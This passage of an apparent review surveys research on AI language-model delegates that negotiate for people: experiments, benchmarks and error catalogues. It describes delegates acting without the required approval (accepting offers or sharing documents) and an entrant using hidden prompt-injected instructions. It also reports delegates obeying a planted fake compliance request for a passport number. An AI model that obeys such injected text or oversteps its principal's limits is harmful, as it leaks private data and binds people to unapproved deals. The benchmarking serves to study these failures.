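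Thinking in rules might explain those refusals. Someone who has to answer every possible offer looks for a principle that covers them all, and an equal split is an obvious one. Programs and plans made without programs gave similar results, which supports this idea. So does the collective-risk experiment, where 31% of those who set up their own delegate had it give 2 in every round, which is an equal share.

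However, people lied more often when they wrote rules. About a quarter of those who had to state what to report for each die roll wrote down a lie, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves. Grosz and colleagues' tougher negotiators also suggest that people don't always choose a fair rule when they program, perhaps because they think the task is to win.

Vagueness has been tested most cleanly, because Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to the different interfaces. Everyone who delegated gave instructions in advance, but cheating was much more common with the examples and the dial than with explicit rules. People who turn a dial towards profit don't have to write "report a six when the die shows a two". The interfaces also differed in the number of options they offered, so vagueness may not explain the entire gap.

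The chance to give a vague instruction also can't explain the extra cheating with the dial by itself. People who wrote in ordinary language could say "make me as much as you can", but they asked for cheating about as often as those who wrote rules. The dial may have led to more cheating because it offered people a ready-made option with a respectable name.

None of the experiments that found more cooperation gave participants a dial for a general goal such as "maximize profit". Participants instead specified an offer, a contribution or a setting, or chose a delegate that followed a simple fixed rule. A useful next experiment would add such a dial to the collective-risk game. If cooperation then collapsed, the benefits of delegation found so far would depend on making people spell out what they want. This matters for language-model delegates because an instruction like "get me the best deal"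 is closer to the dial than to a list of rules.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A principal can also keep the final decision and use a program only for advice. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared different degrees of control in a trading game played by 243 people in groups of three. They traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn one player proposed a trade, and the other two privately accepted or declined it.

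Each group played three games of nine turns, with a different kind of help in each. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. A Coach commented on the player's draft move. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. All three used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the largest possible gain from trade each group achieved. Groups without AI achieved 53.7% in an earlier experiment. Access to the Delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, the Coach by 2.6 and the Advisor by 0.6. Only the Delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons (p = 0.10). The gain is therefore plausible but unproven, especially since the groups without AI were not part of the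 same randomised experiment.

Zhu and colleagues explain this result by a "human filter". People tend to propose cautious trades that look fair, such as one chip for one chip, and they changed or ignored suggestions that would have created more value. The Delegate bypassed this filter, so in this game a program that departed from its principal's own choices could leave the whole group better off.

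The details fit this explanation only partly. Accepted offers made with the Advisor's help created almost as much value as the Delegate's, 3.20 against 3.29. The larger difference was in offers that people made by hand, which created 3.11 in Delegate games and 2.68 in Advisor games. Zhu and colleagues think the Delegate's good proposals improved the market for everyone. But players chose when to use the help, so they may have played different turns by hand in the two games. Time pressure may also have mattered, since the model took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, leaving users of the Advisor and Coach less time to think.

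### Do people want to delegate?

After playing all three games, 44% of Zhu and colleagues' participants said they would choose the Advisor next time. The Delegate was the choice of 19%, fewer than the 21% who wanted no AI, and 15% chose the Coach. One participant who liked the Advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

These people may not have knowingly given up money to stay in control. The instructions deliberately omitted that the model played better than people, and the individual gain from access to the Delegate was small and uncertain. Most participants in the collective-risk experiment also said they would rather play for themselves next time, although groups with delegates had succeeded more often. They had seen only how their own group did, so they had little evidence of how it would have done without delegates. Those who had set up their own delegate were more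 willing to use one again, so some of the reluctance may come from having too little say in what the delegate does.

Distrust also plays a part. When Fernández Domingos and colleagues put people and delegates in the same groups, 80% of the people in failed groups thought the humans had contributed more, but the delegates had actually contributed very slightly more.

Reluctance to delegate may be useful where honesty is at stake. After trying both, 74% of the participants in later studies by Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do the task themselves than delegate it, and the preference was strongest among honest participants. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people do such tasks themselves by default, which would reduce cheating without changing the models.

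Willingness to delegate also depends on the game. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people let a model make just over half of their decisions about whether to trust someone, but only about a quarter of their decisions in the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if both cooperate. Most people wanted to cooperate in the stag hunt and did not want to risk the model doing something else. Keeping the decision made sense because they already knew which move they wanted, and the main benefit of delegating in this experiment was not having to write a justification.

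## How much of an AI delegate's bargaining comes from its principal?

A language model turns its principal's prompt into offers, arguments and concessions. Researchers have tried to measure how much the result depends on the prompt and how much on the model. Their answers seem to conflict, mostly because their experiments let different things vary. Imas and colleagues, who had people write prompts for a car sale, concluded that who writes the prompt matters at least as much as the information and software that all the delegates share. Anthropic, which ran two markets for its own employees, concluded that the model matters much more than the instructions.

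### One car, one goal and many prompts

Imas and colleagues had AI delegates negotiate the price of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal at any price in between split $4,000 between them. Without a deal, neither gained anything. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their delegates then bargained with those of other participants.

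Everyone had the same goal, because the bonus depended only on how much of the $4,000 their delegates won. It was the average amount won in the two roles, divided by 1,000, so someone whose delegates took half each time would earn $2. The shared goal removed one reason for the results to differ. Outside the laboratory, one seller may want a quick sale and another the highest price, and their delegates should then behave differently.

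The delegates' results still varied widely. Imas and colleagues found that people who bargained over the same car directly most often split the money evenly. eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers, gives more detailed figures in its summary of the study, *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. About 35% of the human deals were even splits, compared with about 14% of the delegates', and the variance of the results was 16.5% higher with delegates.

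That difference is fairly small, since 16.5% more variance means only about 8% more standard deviation. Part of it could also be due to chance, because the human comparison had 304 people, or about 152 pairs. Imas and colleagues say only that delegation led to more dispersion "if anything". It is safer to conclude that giving everyone the same model did not make their results more alike.

To find the source of the variation, the researchers estimated how well each author's delegates did across opponents. Differences between authors explained about 73% of the variation, according to notes on a talk by Imas. If only randomness in the model's replies had caused the variation, this figure would have been close to zero. The prompts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) explained 63%. The authors' traits and backgrounds, such as demographics, personality and negotiating experience,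 explained about 17%.

These percentages overlap and can't be added, because an author's average result already includes the effect of that author's prompt. Each person wrote only one prompt for each role, so it is impossible to separate the author's effect from that of the wording they happened to choose. The 17% is therefore a more cautious estimate of how much comes from lasting traits, though it leaves out unmeasured traits.

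The remaining 27% may not all be random, because an average for each author misses how particular prompts interact. For example, two stubborn prompts may each do well against softer opponents but fail to reach a deal with each other.

### What an author passes on

The delegates were not told their principals' gender or personality, but both helped predict how well the delegates did, so the differences in performance must have come from the prompts. eLLMo reports that women selling the car did worse than men when they negotiated directly, but women's seller delegates did better than men's.

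A delegate's bargaining can therefore depend heavily on its principal without resembling how the principal bargains. Some people who dislike confrontation may write careful plans, which a model then carries out without the discomfort they would feel. The study can't test this for individuals because no one both wrote a prompt and bargained directly.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to make a delegate pursue one's own objective "machine fluency". Since everyone in the car sale had the same objective, more fluent participants should have earned more. eLLMo treats everything that the measured traits didn't explain as fluency, but the unexplained part also includes randomness and the effects of particular pairings. It may also include differences in effort. For a bonus of around $2, some participants may have tested many versions of a prompt while others wrote a few lines and stopped. Such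 differences might shrink if people were selling their own cars.

Imas and colleagues also introduce the term "specification hazard" for the risk that a delegate pursues something other than its principal's objective because the instruction leaves room for it. Economists usually worry about moral hazard, where an employee slacks off when nobody can see, and they try to prevent it with pay that rewards results. A language model doesn't work for pay, so the principal has to rely on the wording of the prompt and on how the model was trained. eLLMo gives the example of a seller's delegate that is told to get the best deal possible and takes this to mean avoiding conflict or finishing in few rounds. The seller gets a deal but may never learn that a higher price was available.

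### Does it pay to ask for toughness?

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) examines which prompts worked in about 120,000 negotiations from the MIT-led competition (the later total is more than 180,000). The 253 entrants wrote their own prompts, but every delegate ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A larger model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs.

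Delegates with warm prompts reached more deals. They also earned more points in negotiations over several issues, such as a lease or a job offer, where both sides can gain by trading concessions. They earned more because fewer of their negotiations broke down. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm delegates had claimed less and dominant ones more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warm delegate closes 90% of its negotiations and gets 45 points from each deal, while a dominant one closes 70% and gets 55. The warm delegate averages 40.5 points per negotiation and the dominant one 38.5. If the dominant delegate closed 80% instead, it would average 44, more than the warm one. So the value of warmth depends on how readily the other side walks away, and the organisers had told all delegates they could do so. The entrant who asked for "ruthless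 tactics" lost many deals this way.

In Project Deal, telling a delegate to bargain hard seemed to make little difference to prices. One participant didn't want coworkers to think of him as a haggler, while another told his delegate to start with very low offers. Claude read the interviews and judged which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Goods from sellers who had asked for this sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and no longer statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which was not significant either.

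However, an asking price is also an instruction. If the higher asking prices led to higher selling prices, these principals did influence the bargaining, through the price they set rather than the tone they requested. Their belongings may also have been worth more. Anthropic's result is therefore about the manner of bargaining, and a principal's other instructions may still matter.

The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a useful effect from aggressive instructions. Goods were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell when the seller was aggressive and 6.6 points more likely when Opus offered them instead of Haiku, but neither effect is statistically significant. The p-value for aggressive sellers implies a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points less likely to sell to 18 points more likely. For aggressive buyers, the interval runs from saving about $3.30 per item to paying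 about $4.50 extra. Opus saved buyers $2.45, so aggressive instructions could have saved them just as much without Project Deal detecting it.

This imprecision arises because participants chose for themselves whether to ask for toughness, so the tough and friendly sellers were different people selling different things. By contrast, Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same item across several runs of the market.

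Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled test because the researchers varied the instructions themselves. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read, and sent a delegate to an open trading floor. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* puts the number of participants at 201. Half of the delegates had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. The ruthless delegates scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale that Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* describes as running from 0 to 1.

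The instructions changed the delegates' behavior. Cooperative delegates were twice as likely to accept a lower-ranked book, but this had little effect on the average score.

Toughness helped slightly in Project Swap, while warmth helped in the competition. One likely reason is that a delegate in the book market could try someone else after a failed negotiation, but a competition entrant got nothing if a negotiation broke down. The instructions also differed, since Anthropic's cooperative delegates had to care about other people's results, whereas a warm delegate can be charming and still refuse a worse book.

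### Does it pay to have the stronger model?

Anthropic ran the Project Deal market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, then Anthropic's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, and participants didn't know which run it was until they completed a survey.

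For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are fairly large given the average price of $20.05. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. Anthropic notes that the averages include only completed sales, so they may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

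In Project Swap, replacing Haiku with Opus raised a delegate's score by 0.12, six times the gain from ruthless instructions. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) offers some support from outside Anthropic. When its buyer delegates, which had a budget, bargained with seller delegates that knew the wholesale price, some models did better than others. Anthropic describes its own findings as similar.

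Imas and colleagues also tried better models in the car sale, but found "not much of a difference", according to Imas's slides. That result may depend on whether one side or both got the better model. In Project Deal, an Opus seller raised the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowered it by $2.45. Switching both sides from Haiku to Opus would therefore raise the estimated price by only $0.23, so an experiment that upgraded everyone at once would show almost no change in prices. But if only one side upgraded, the other would lose money.

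In the design game, this can lead principals to spend too much on models. Suppose two principals are haggling over a single price, and the stronger model costs each of them $1 more. Each gains by upgrading, whatever the other does, because the upgrade improves the price by about $2.50. If both upgrade, the price hardly changes and each has spent the extra dollar. The opposite happened in Madmon and Tennenholtz's contract example, where stronger models created value for both sides and the principals bought too little. Real markets probably contain some of each, and Opus users in Project Deal did complete more deals.

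The findings may also differ because the prompts left different amounts for the model to decide. An author in the car sale could plan the opening offer, the size of each concession and the price at which to stop. A Project Deal participant gave one short interview about everything they might buy or sell, so the delegate had to decide which goods to pursue, whom to approach and how to open. This gave a stronger model more chances to do better. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by giving the same models both detailed plans and brief requests.

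### Telling the delegate what one wants

Everyone's goal in the car sale was fixed and easy to state, so the sale didn't test a problem most principals face, which is getting a delegate to understand what they want. In Project Swap, the delegate first had to learn which books its principal would like. Participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with those of their delegates. After a five-minute chat, the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books.

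Ten books make 45 pairs, and the delegates got about 27 of them right. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but random guessing would get about 22 or 23. Anthropic found that the delegates traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the participants.

This makes the 0.12 gain from the stronger model harder to interpret. According to Clubic, the score used a ranking that Claude had drawn up, so a delegate could improve its score by getting a book that Claude ranked higher, even if the participant would have preferred the old one. For a typical pair of books, the participant would prefer the old one about 39% of the time. The participants' own gain from the stronger model was probably smaller than 0.12, and their gain from ruthlessness was probably smaller than 0.02.

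Anthropic found that instructions mattered less than the model, but the instructions it compared covered only two ways of bargaining. It did not test a longer interview, which might have helped more than either a ruthless instruction or a better model.

### Why the percentages can't settle the question

The studies varied very different things:

| Experiment | How instructions differed | How models differed | Main result |
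|---|---|---|---|
| **Imas and colleagues, car sale** | About 300 people wrote their own, with the same goal | One model in the main comparison | Authors explained about 73% of the variation |
| **Vaccaro and colleagues, competition** | 253 people wrote their own | One model | Warm prompts got more deals but less from each |
| **Anthropic, Project Deal** | Participants chose what to ask for in an interview | Opus or Haiku, at random | Opus sellers got $2.68 more per item, with no significant effect of aggression |
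| **Anthropic, Project Swap** | Researchers chose a ruthless or a cooperative instruction | Opus or Haiku | Opus added 0.12 and ruthlessness 0.02 |

The share of variation that prompts explain depends on how different the prompts are and on what else varies. If differences between prompts contribute 73 units of variance in a market and everything else contributes 27, prompts explain 73% of the variance. If all the delegates use the same model, the choice of model explains none of it, even if switching models would greatly change how they bargain.

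If half of the delegates get a stronger model that improves their results by 10 points, or one standard deviation of the original results, this adds 25 units of variance, and the prompts' share falls from 73% to 58%. If two standard prompts whose results are 2 points apart then replace all the different ones, the prompts contribute only 1 unit of variance, or about 2% of the total, while the model contributes 47%. This second drop in the prompts' share occurs because the experiment includes fewer kinds of prompt, even though the delegates respond to any given prompt exactly as before.

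The 73% in the car sale is consistent with the small effect of instructions in Project Swap, because hundreds of people writing their own plans will produce some very good and some very bad ones, while two sensible instructions from the same researchers will probably be much closer in quality. Similarly, comparing a company's most capable model with its smallest makes the model look more important than comparing two similar models would.

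A principal would rather know how much more money a better prompt or a better model would bring in. To measure this, researchers would need to run a few hundred people's prompts on several models, upgrading one side at a time. They could then compare the gain from replacing a typical prompt with a good one to the gain from replacing a weak model with a strong one.

The answer may also change as models improve. A delegate called NegoMate won the MIT competition. According to MIT Sloan, its prompt told the model to reason step by step and to prepare for every negotiation by working out its goals, the importance of each issue and when to walk away. GPT-4o-mini needed to be told to do this. Many newer models reason before they answer without being asked, so the same prompt might now bring a smaller advantage. The studies could therefore disagree partly because they used models of different ages.

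Another successful entrant, Inject+Voss, used hidden instructions to trick opposing delegates into revealing private information. The trick worked only because the opponents' model had a weakness, so part of the entrant's success came from the interaction between its prompt and that model.

### Who took part and who ran the studies

Anthropic sells both Opus and Haiku and benefits if people believe a stronger model gets them better deals. It also relied on Claude to interview the participants in Project Deal, to judge which of them wanted aggressive bargaining, and to produce the ranking behind the Project Swap scores. But it published several results unfavorable to its products, such as the invented personal details and the weak evidence that users noticed any benefit from Opus.

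The participants were also an unusual group of volunteers from an AI company, who traded with coworkers they would see again. They were probably more alike than the general public in how they talk to a model, which would make differences in instructions look less important. Random assignment of the models supports the comparison of Opus with Haiku within this group, but the size of the gap might be different in other groups.

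The competition's entrants were also volunteers, recruited through LinkedIn and negotiation courses and attracted by prizes. They had several days to refine their prompts for the final round. The link between warmth and success is a correlation, since nobody assigned entrants to write warm or cold prompts, and people who write warm prompts may also prepare better in other ways. eLLMo's commercial interest is the opposite of Anthropic's, because it sells carefully specified simulated customers and benefits if people believe that the prompt matters most.

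### Would a principal notice a worse delegate?

Anthropic concluded from the survey that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. They also ranked the results of the four runs. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the result from Opus and 11 the one from Haiku.

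These numbers fit the idea that people didn't notice, but 28 people are too few to establish it. The true share who would prefer the Opus result could be from about 40 to 80%. Participants also ranked whole sets of purchases and sales, so getting a book or bicycle they really wanted could easily have mattered more than losing a few dollars on the price.

Ordinary users would find it even harder to tell whether their delegate bargained well. Anthropic showed its participants the results of all four runs, but someone who sends a delegate into a real market sees only one result and can't see what a different model or prompt would have got them. People may therefore keep using a poor delegate for a long time, especially if its messages sound competent.

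According to Realtid, Vaccaro told the Financial Times that powerful models could bring negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, but that gaps in bargaining power could grow if the best delegates go mainly to those with the most resources. Machine fluency could widen these gaps further if the people who can afford better models are also better at instructing them.

Anthropic's researchers suggest borrowing from the rules for human representatives. American stockbrokers must look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers propose that AI delegates may need a similar certification, plus a test of whether they have understood their clients. The test of understanding seems more useful for a market like Project Swap, where the delegates traded well but often didn't know which book their principals wanted. It would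 have to be repeated for each principal, since a model that understands one person after five minutes may misunderstand the next.

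## What mistakes do AI delegates make when they bargain for someone?

A price or a deal rate alone is not enough to tell whether a delegate bargained badly or just had a weak position. Suppose a delegate sells a used printer for $52, and its principal would have taken $50. If the buyer would have paid at most $53, the delegate won $2 of the $3 available, but if the buyer would have paid $90, it won only $2 of $40. Making no deal would have been a failure with either buyer, but the right result with one who would pay only $45.

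Most tests set one language model against another. This makes a delegate's mistakes harder to identify because, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TERMS-Bench*, the result also depends on an opponent whose preferences the tester doesn't know. They instead use a scripted counterpart with a known limit, urgency and bargaining style, and they score negotiations where a deal is possible separately from those where none is. The leading models closed nearly all the possible deals but differed in how much they gained from them, how well they judged the counterpart and how reliably they obeyed the rules.

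### Bargaining compared with ideal play

Another kind of benchmark is what ideal players would do, which *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) calculates for a supply contract. The goods cost the seller $30 each to make, and the buyer can resell them for $60 each. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the seller considers both equally likely. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

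The benchmark is a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible given its beliefs about what it can't see, and uses the rules of probability to update those beliefs from the other side's moves. Each side also has a discount factor, which sets how much value a deal loses with each round. With a factor of 0.9, the deal is worth 10% less each round. Ideal players would need 1.25 rounds on average. When the buyer opens, the offer reveals the buyer's demand, and the seller accepts. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that ends the bargaining in round two.

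Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against copies of themselves 2,160 times. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit, but they took 2.98 rounds on average. After discounting for this delay, they kept 66.2% of the largest possible profit, compared with 96.4% for ideal players.

Real principals might lose much less from the delay. A round between two programs takes seconds, and the discount factors were only numbers in the prompt, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test. The three flagship models took the longest, at 3.25 rounds, and achieved 98.9% of the possible profit before discounting. The three older baseline models took 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0%, so a firm in no hurry would prefer the flagship models.

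Poor contract terms caused 63% of the profit lost before discounting, more than failed negotiations and loss-making deals combined. The best order equals expected demand, because an extra unit earns $30 if it sells and loses $30 if it doesn't. Buyers who made the first offer came close to this, asking for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 on average, which is too few units when demand is high and too many when it is low. A contract for 60 units would reduce the two sides' joint profit by about $366, from a possible $2,161 with high demand or $961 with low demand.

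The delegates also divided the profit more evenly than ideal players would in equilibrium. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer got 40% instead of about 13%. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71% instead of about 91%. The more even split helps one principal at the other's expense, but it isn't necessarily a mistake by either delegate, because equilibrium play is only sure to be best against an opponent who also plays the equilibrium. For example, offering 13% would be a mistake against a delegate that refuses anything below 40%.

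When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained against itself, the buyer got 91% of the profit on average, which could mean that the model buys well or that it sells badly. Liang and Xu then paired it with the OpenAI and Google flagship models and found that its weakness was in selling. It got about 60% of the profit as a buyer, between the other two models, but only 27% as a seller, the least of the three.

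### Deals that lose money

The prompts told every delegate to reject contracts with an expected loss. When bargaining against themselves, the flagship models never accepted such a contract, the middle group accepted one in 0.6% of cases, and the baseline models accepted one in 19.2%. Among the baseline models, the rate was 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only one that can reason before it answers, compared with 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini. The latter two were also the oldest models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

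Liang and Xu note that such a deal could come from a miscalculation or from ignoring the instruction. An older result suggests that miscalculation was the main problem for GPT-4o-mini. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, it exceeded its budget at a rate of 0.36%, the lowest of nine models. The prompt stated the budget, so the delegate only had to compare it with the price. In the supply contract, a buyer had to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand, and GPT-4o-mini accepted a loss as a buyer 34% of the time. It also closed relatively few deals in the older study, which gave it fewer chances to overspend, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

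### The Yale tournament

A strong opponent can also push a delegate into a losing deal. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models in December 2026. The description matches a tournament that Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had reported in April in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. The tournament used models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model bargained with every model, including itself, as buyer and as seller. Each pairing covered the same 600 listings, of which 400 allowed a deal that benefited both sides and 200 did not.

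The model o3 won the largest share of the available gain in both roles, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller, and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own cost and then conceded quickly. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It won only 24% of the gain and closed the fewest deals (86%).

This does not necessarily conflict with the MIT competition, where warm delegates closed more deals, because a delegate can be friendly without giving way on price. The prompts may also have favoured o3, because they recommended bold opening offers and o3 may have followed that advice best. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, o3 closed fewer deals than average as a seller.

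When a good deal was possible, each model accepted a loss in less than 1% of negotiations. When no good deal was possible, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 23 of 1,000 negotiations and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 19. The results for individual pairings imply that o3 was the buyer in all of these sales. A delegate's error rate against weak opponents may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do against a strong one.

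### Revealing the principal's limit

In 2025, *The Automated but Risky Game* provided the first catalogue of delegates' bargaining errors. Its buyers had budgets ranging from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the list price. With the largest budgets, some paid more than the list price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that amount.

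*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures how much a principal loses when its delegate reveals the principal's reservation value, the worst offer the principal would accept. In its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a delegate negotiates for a simulated principal against a scripted counterparty in disputes and sales such as refunds, hospital bills and rental deposits. The counterparty starts with a poor offer and, after each rejection or counterproposal, moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a hidden ceiling. The ceiling rises if the delegate provides useful evidence, such as a receipt, or successfully escalates the complaint. If the delegate reveals the reservation value, the counterparty offers exactly that and stays there.

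Liu scores a deal worth *v* as

*(v − r) / (v\* − r)*,

where *r* is the reservation value and *v\** is the best result that a faithful delegate could achieve. A deal at the principal's limit scores 0 and the best deal scores 1. In one negotiation, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The delegate, running on Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to the authorities unless they agreed on at least $145. It got $145, for a score of 0.

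A careful rule-based delegate averaged 0.70, and adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced this to 0.00. The script guarantees the zero, so the informative result is the 0.70 that the delegate had to lose. Liu also added such a sentence to the messages of two language models. Their scores fell by 0.30 and 0.32 in cases where they reached a deal both with and without the added sentence and had not already revealed the limit themselves. They probably lost less than the rule-based delegate because they had won less. None of the 17 models tested averaged more than 0.32.

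Revealing a limit can help a principal when that limit is higher than the least she would accept. In the ten-unit game, the responder would have accepted 1, but she gained because the proposer knew her program would refuse offers below 4. Liu's delegates revealed their principals' true limits, which left the principals with nothing above them.

All but one of the models revealed the limit more often than they broke it. Depending on the model, they stated it in 2–80% of negotiations and accepted a deal beyond it in 1–26%.

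### Acting without permission

Liu bases the benchmark on duties that human agents owe their principals under American law. Loyalty means never accepting terms worse than the principal's current limit. Obedience to authority means asking before taking a step that needs approval, and confidentiality means not revealing the limit or other private facts. An agent achieves a "faithful success" only if it reaches the right outcome, which may be no deal, without breaching any of these duties.

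The simulated principal lets the delegate accept good offers without asking but requires it to ask about offers closer to the limit. The delegate also needs approval to share some documents. Asking takes only one turn, but the models accepted an offer or shared a document without the required approval in 2–23% of negotiations. In some negotiations the principal demanded better terms partway through, and 13% of the deals reached afterward met the old limit but not the new one.

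The other side can also hide instructions in its messages. One message claimed that a compliance check required the account holder's passport number and home address, and a delegate supplied both. Models followed such instructions in 5–57% of the negotiations that contained them.

The models achieved faithful success in 6–75% of negotiations, compared with 92% for the careful rule-based delegate, whose rules drew on knowledge of how Liu generated the scenarios. Models that closed more deals were usually more faithful too, but 48% of all the models' deals involved at least one breach, so knowing that a deal was reached tells a principal little about how the delegate reached it.

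These rates probably overstate the problem for the best commercial models. Liu tested only open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters and turned their reasoning off or set it low where possible.

### Which early errors remain

*The Automated but Risky Game* identified four main kinds of error, and newer models seem to have largely overcome some of them:

| Error | Older models | Newer models |
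|---|---|---|
| **Breaking a budget or cost limit** | Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget at a rate of 12%, and o3 at 3% | Liang and Xu found no loss-making deals in 720 negotiations between identical flagships, and 3 in 1,440 between different ones |
| **Overpaying** | Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the list price | Liu's models still often revealed their limits, but the benchmark has no list prices |
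| **Deadlock** | Weak buyers with small budgets kept bargaining until the 30-round limit | Liang and Xu's flagships always reached a deal, but a profitable deal was always possible |
| **Settling early** | Discounts were nearly 9 points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest | Zhang and colleagues' leading models still differed in how much they gained |

The older evidence that delegates settle early is weaker than it looks. A buyer with a budget below the list price can stay within it only by getting a discount, so smaller budgets would come with larger discounts even if every delegate tried equally hard.

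### Failures of skill and failures of loyalty

A delegate can pursue its principal's goal badly, for example by proposing 60 units to every buyer or conceding too quickly. It can also break an instruction that takes no bargaining skill to follow, as when it accepts an offer without the required approval. This second mistake is a failure of loyalty to the instruction, though it doesn't imply that the model was acting for the other side.

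Zhang and colleagues locate failures of skill by having a delegate bargain first normally, then with the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, and finally with the traits themselves. Any improvement when the delegate gets the probabilities measures how badly it drew conclusions from what it saw. Any further improvement when it gets the traits measures how much it lost by not knowing what nobody could have known. The remaining gap between the delegate and a calculated best strategy measures how badly it used what it knew. A similar test could help explain why GPT-4o-mini accepted losses. If the prompt gave the expected profit of every offer and the model still accepted losses, miscalculation could not be the reason.

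Unprofitable deals and breaches of duty may need different remedies. Better arithmetic should prevent many unprofitable deals, and Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. Liu found that giving Qwen3.5-9B a checklist of duties did not significantly increase faithful success. Code that checked binding steps stopped nearly all unauthorised deals, but it didn't read the messages, so the model could still reveal secrets. Another set of instructions reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

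### What simulated counterparties cannot show

A scripted counterparty makes comparisons fair, but its author decides how much each mistake harms the delegate. Liu's counterparty always exploits a revealed limit perfectly, whereas current language models often fail to do so, so the measured harm from an explicit disclosure is a worst case. But Liu's checks miss paraphrased disclosures and limits that an opponent could infer from a pattern of concessions, so the total harm from leaks could be greater than measured.

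Simulations also leave out much of what surrounds a real negotiation. A supplier who feels cheated may deliver late or refuse to deal again, but the simulated counterparties have no future business to withhold. Businesses also use cost databases, approval rules and human sign-off, which may catch errors before they matter. Liang and Xu deliberately left out these protections, so their error rates apply only to the models on their own.

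The simulated principals are also unrealistic because they know their exact limits and state them clearly. A delegate can score perfectly on these benchmarks and still have too little information about what a real person wants. This lack of information was the main problem in Anthropic's Project Swap.

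## Should a principal tell its own delegate the truth?

Liu's simulated principals always stated their true limits, but a real principal could state a false one. An instruction is a move in the design game, so it makes sense for a principal to misreport a value or a limit whenever that would lead the delegate to get the principal a better result. Auctions are the easiest place to see when misreporting helps, because the whole instruction can be a single number.

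### A delegate that bids the reported value

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a principal values an item at 1 and sends a delegate that bids whatever value the principal reports. The only rival's bid is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

A report of *r* then wins with probability *r*. In the first-price auction each win earns 1 − *r*, so the expected payoff is *r*(1 − *r*). This peaks at one quarter, when the principal reports one half. An honest report of 1 always wins but earns nothing, because the principal pays what the item is worth. In the second-price auction the price is the rival's bid, which averages *r*/2 when the delegate wins. The expected payoff is therefore *r*(1 − *r*/2), which is highest when the report is honest.

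| Report | First-price payoff | Second-price payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| **0.75** | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| **1 (honest)** | 0 | 0.5 |

Honesty is best in the second-price auction even if the rival's bids follow some other pattern. The value the principal reports affects whether the delegate wins but not what it pays if it wins. Understating the value can only make the delegate lose auctions worth winning, and overstating it can only add wins at prices above what the item is worth. But this argument assumes that the rival would bid the same whatever the principal reported.

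### Delegates that learn by minimising regret

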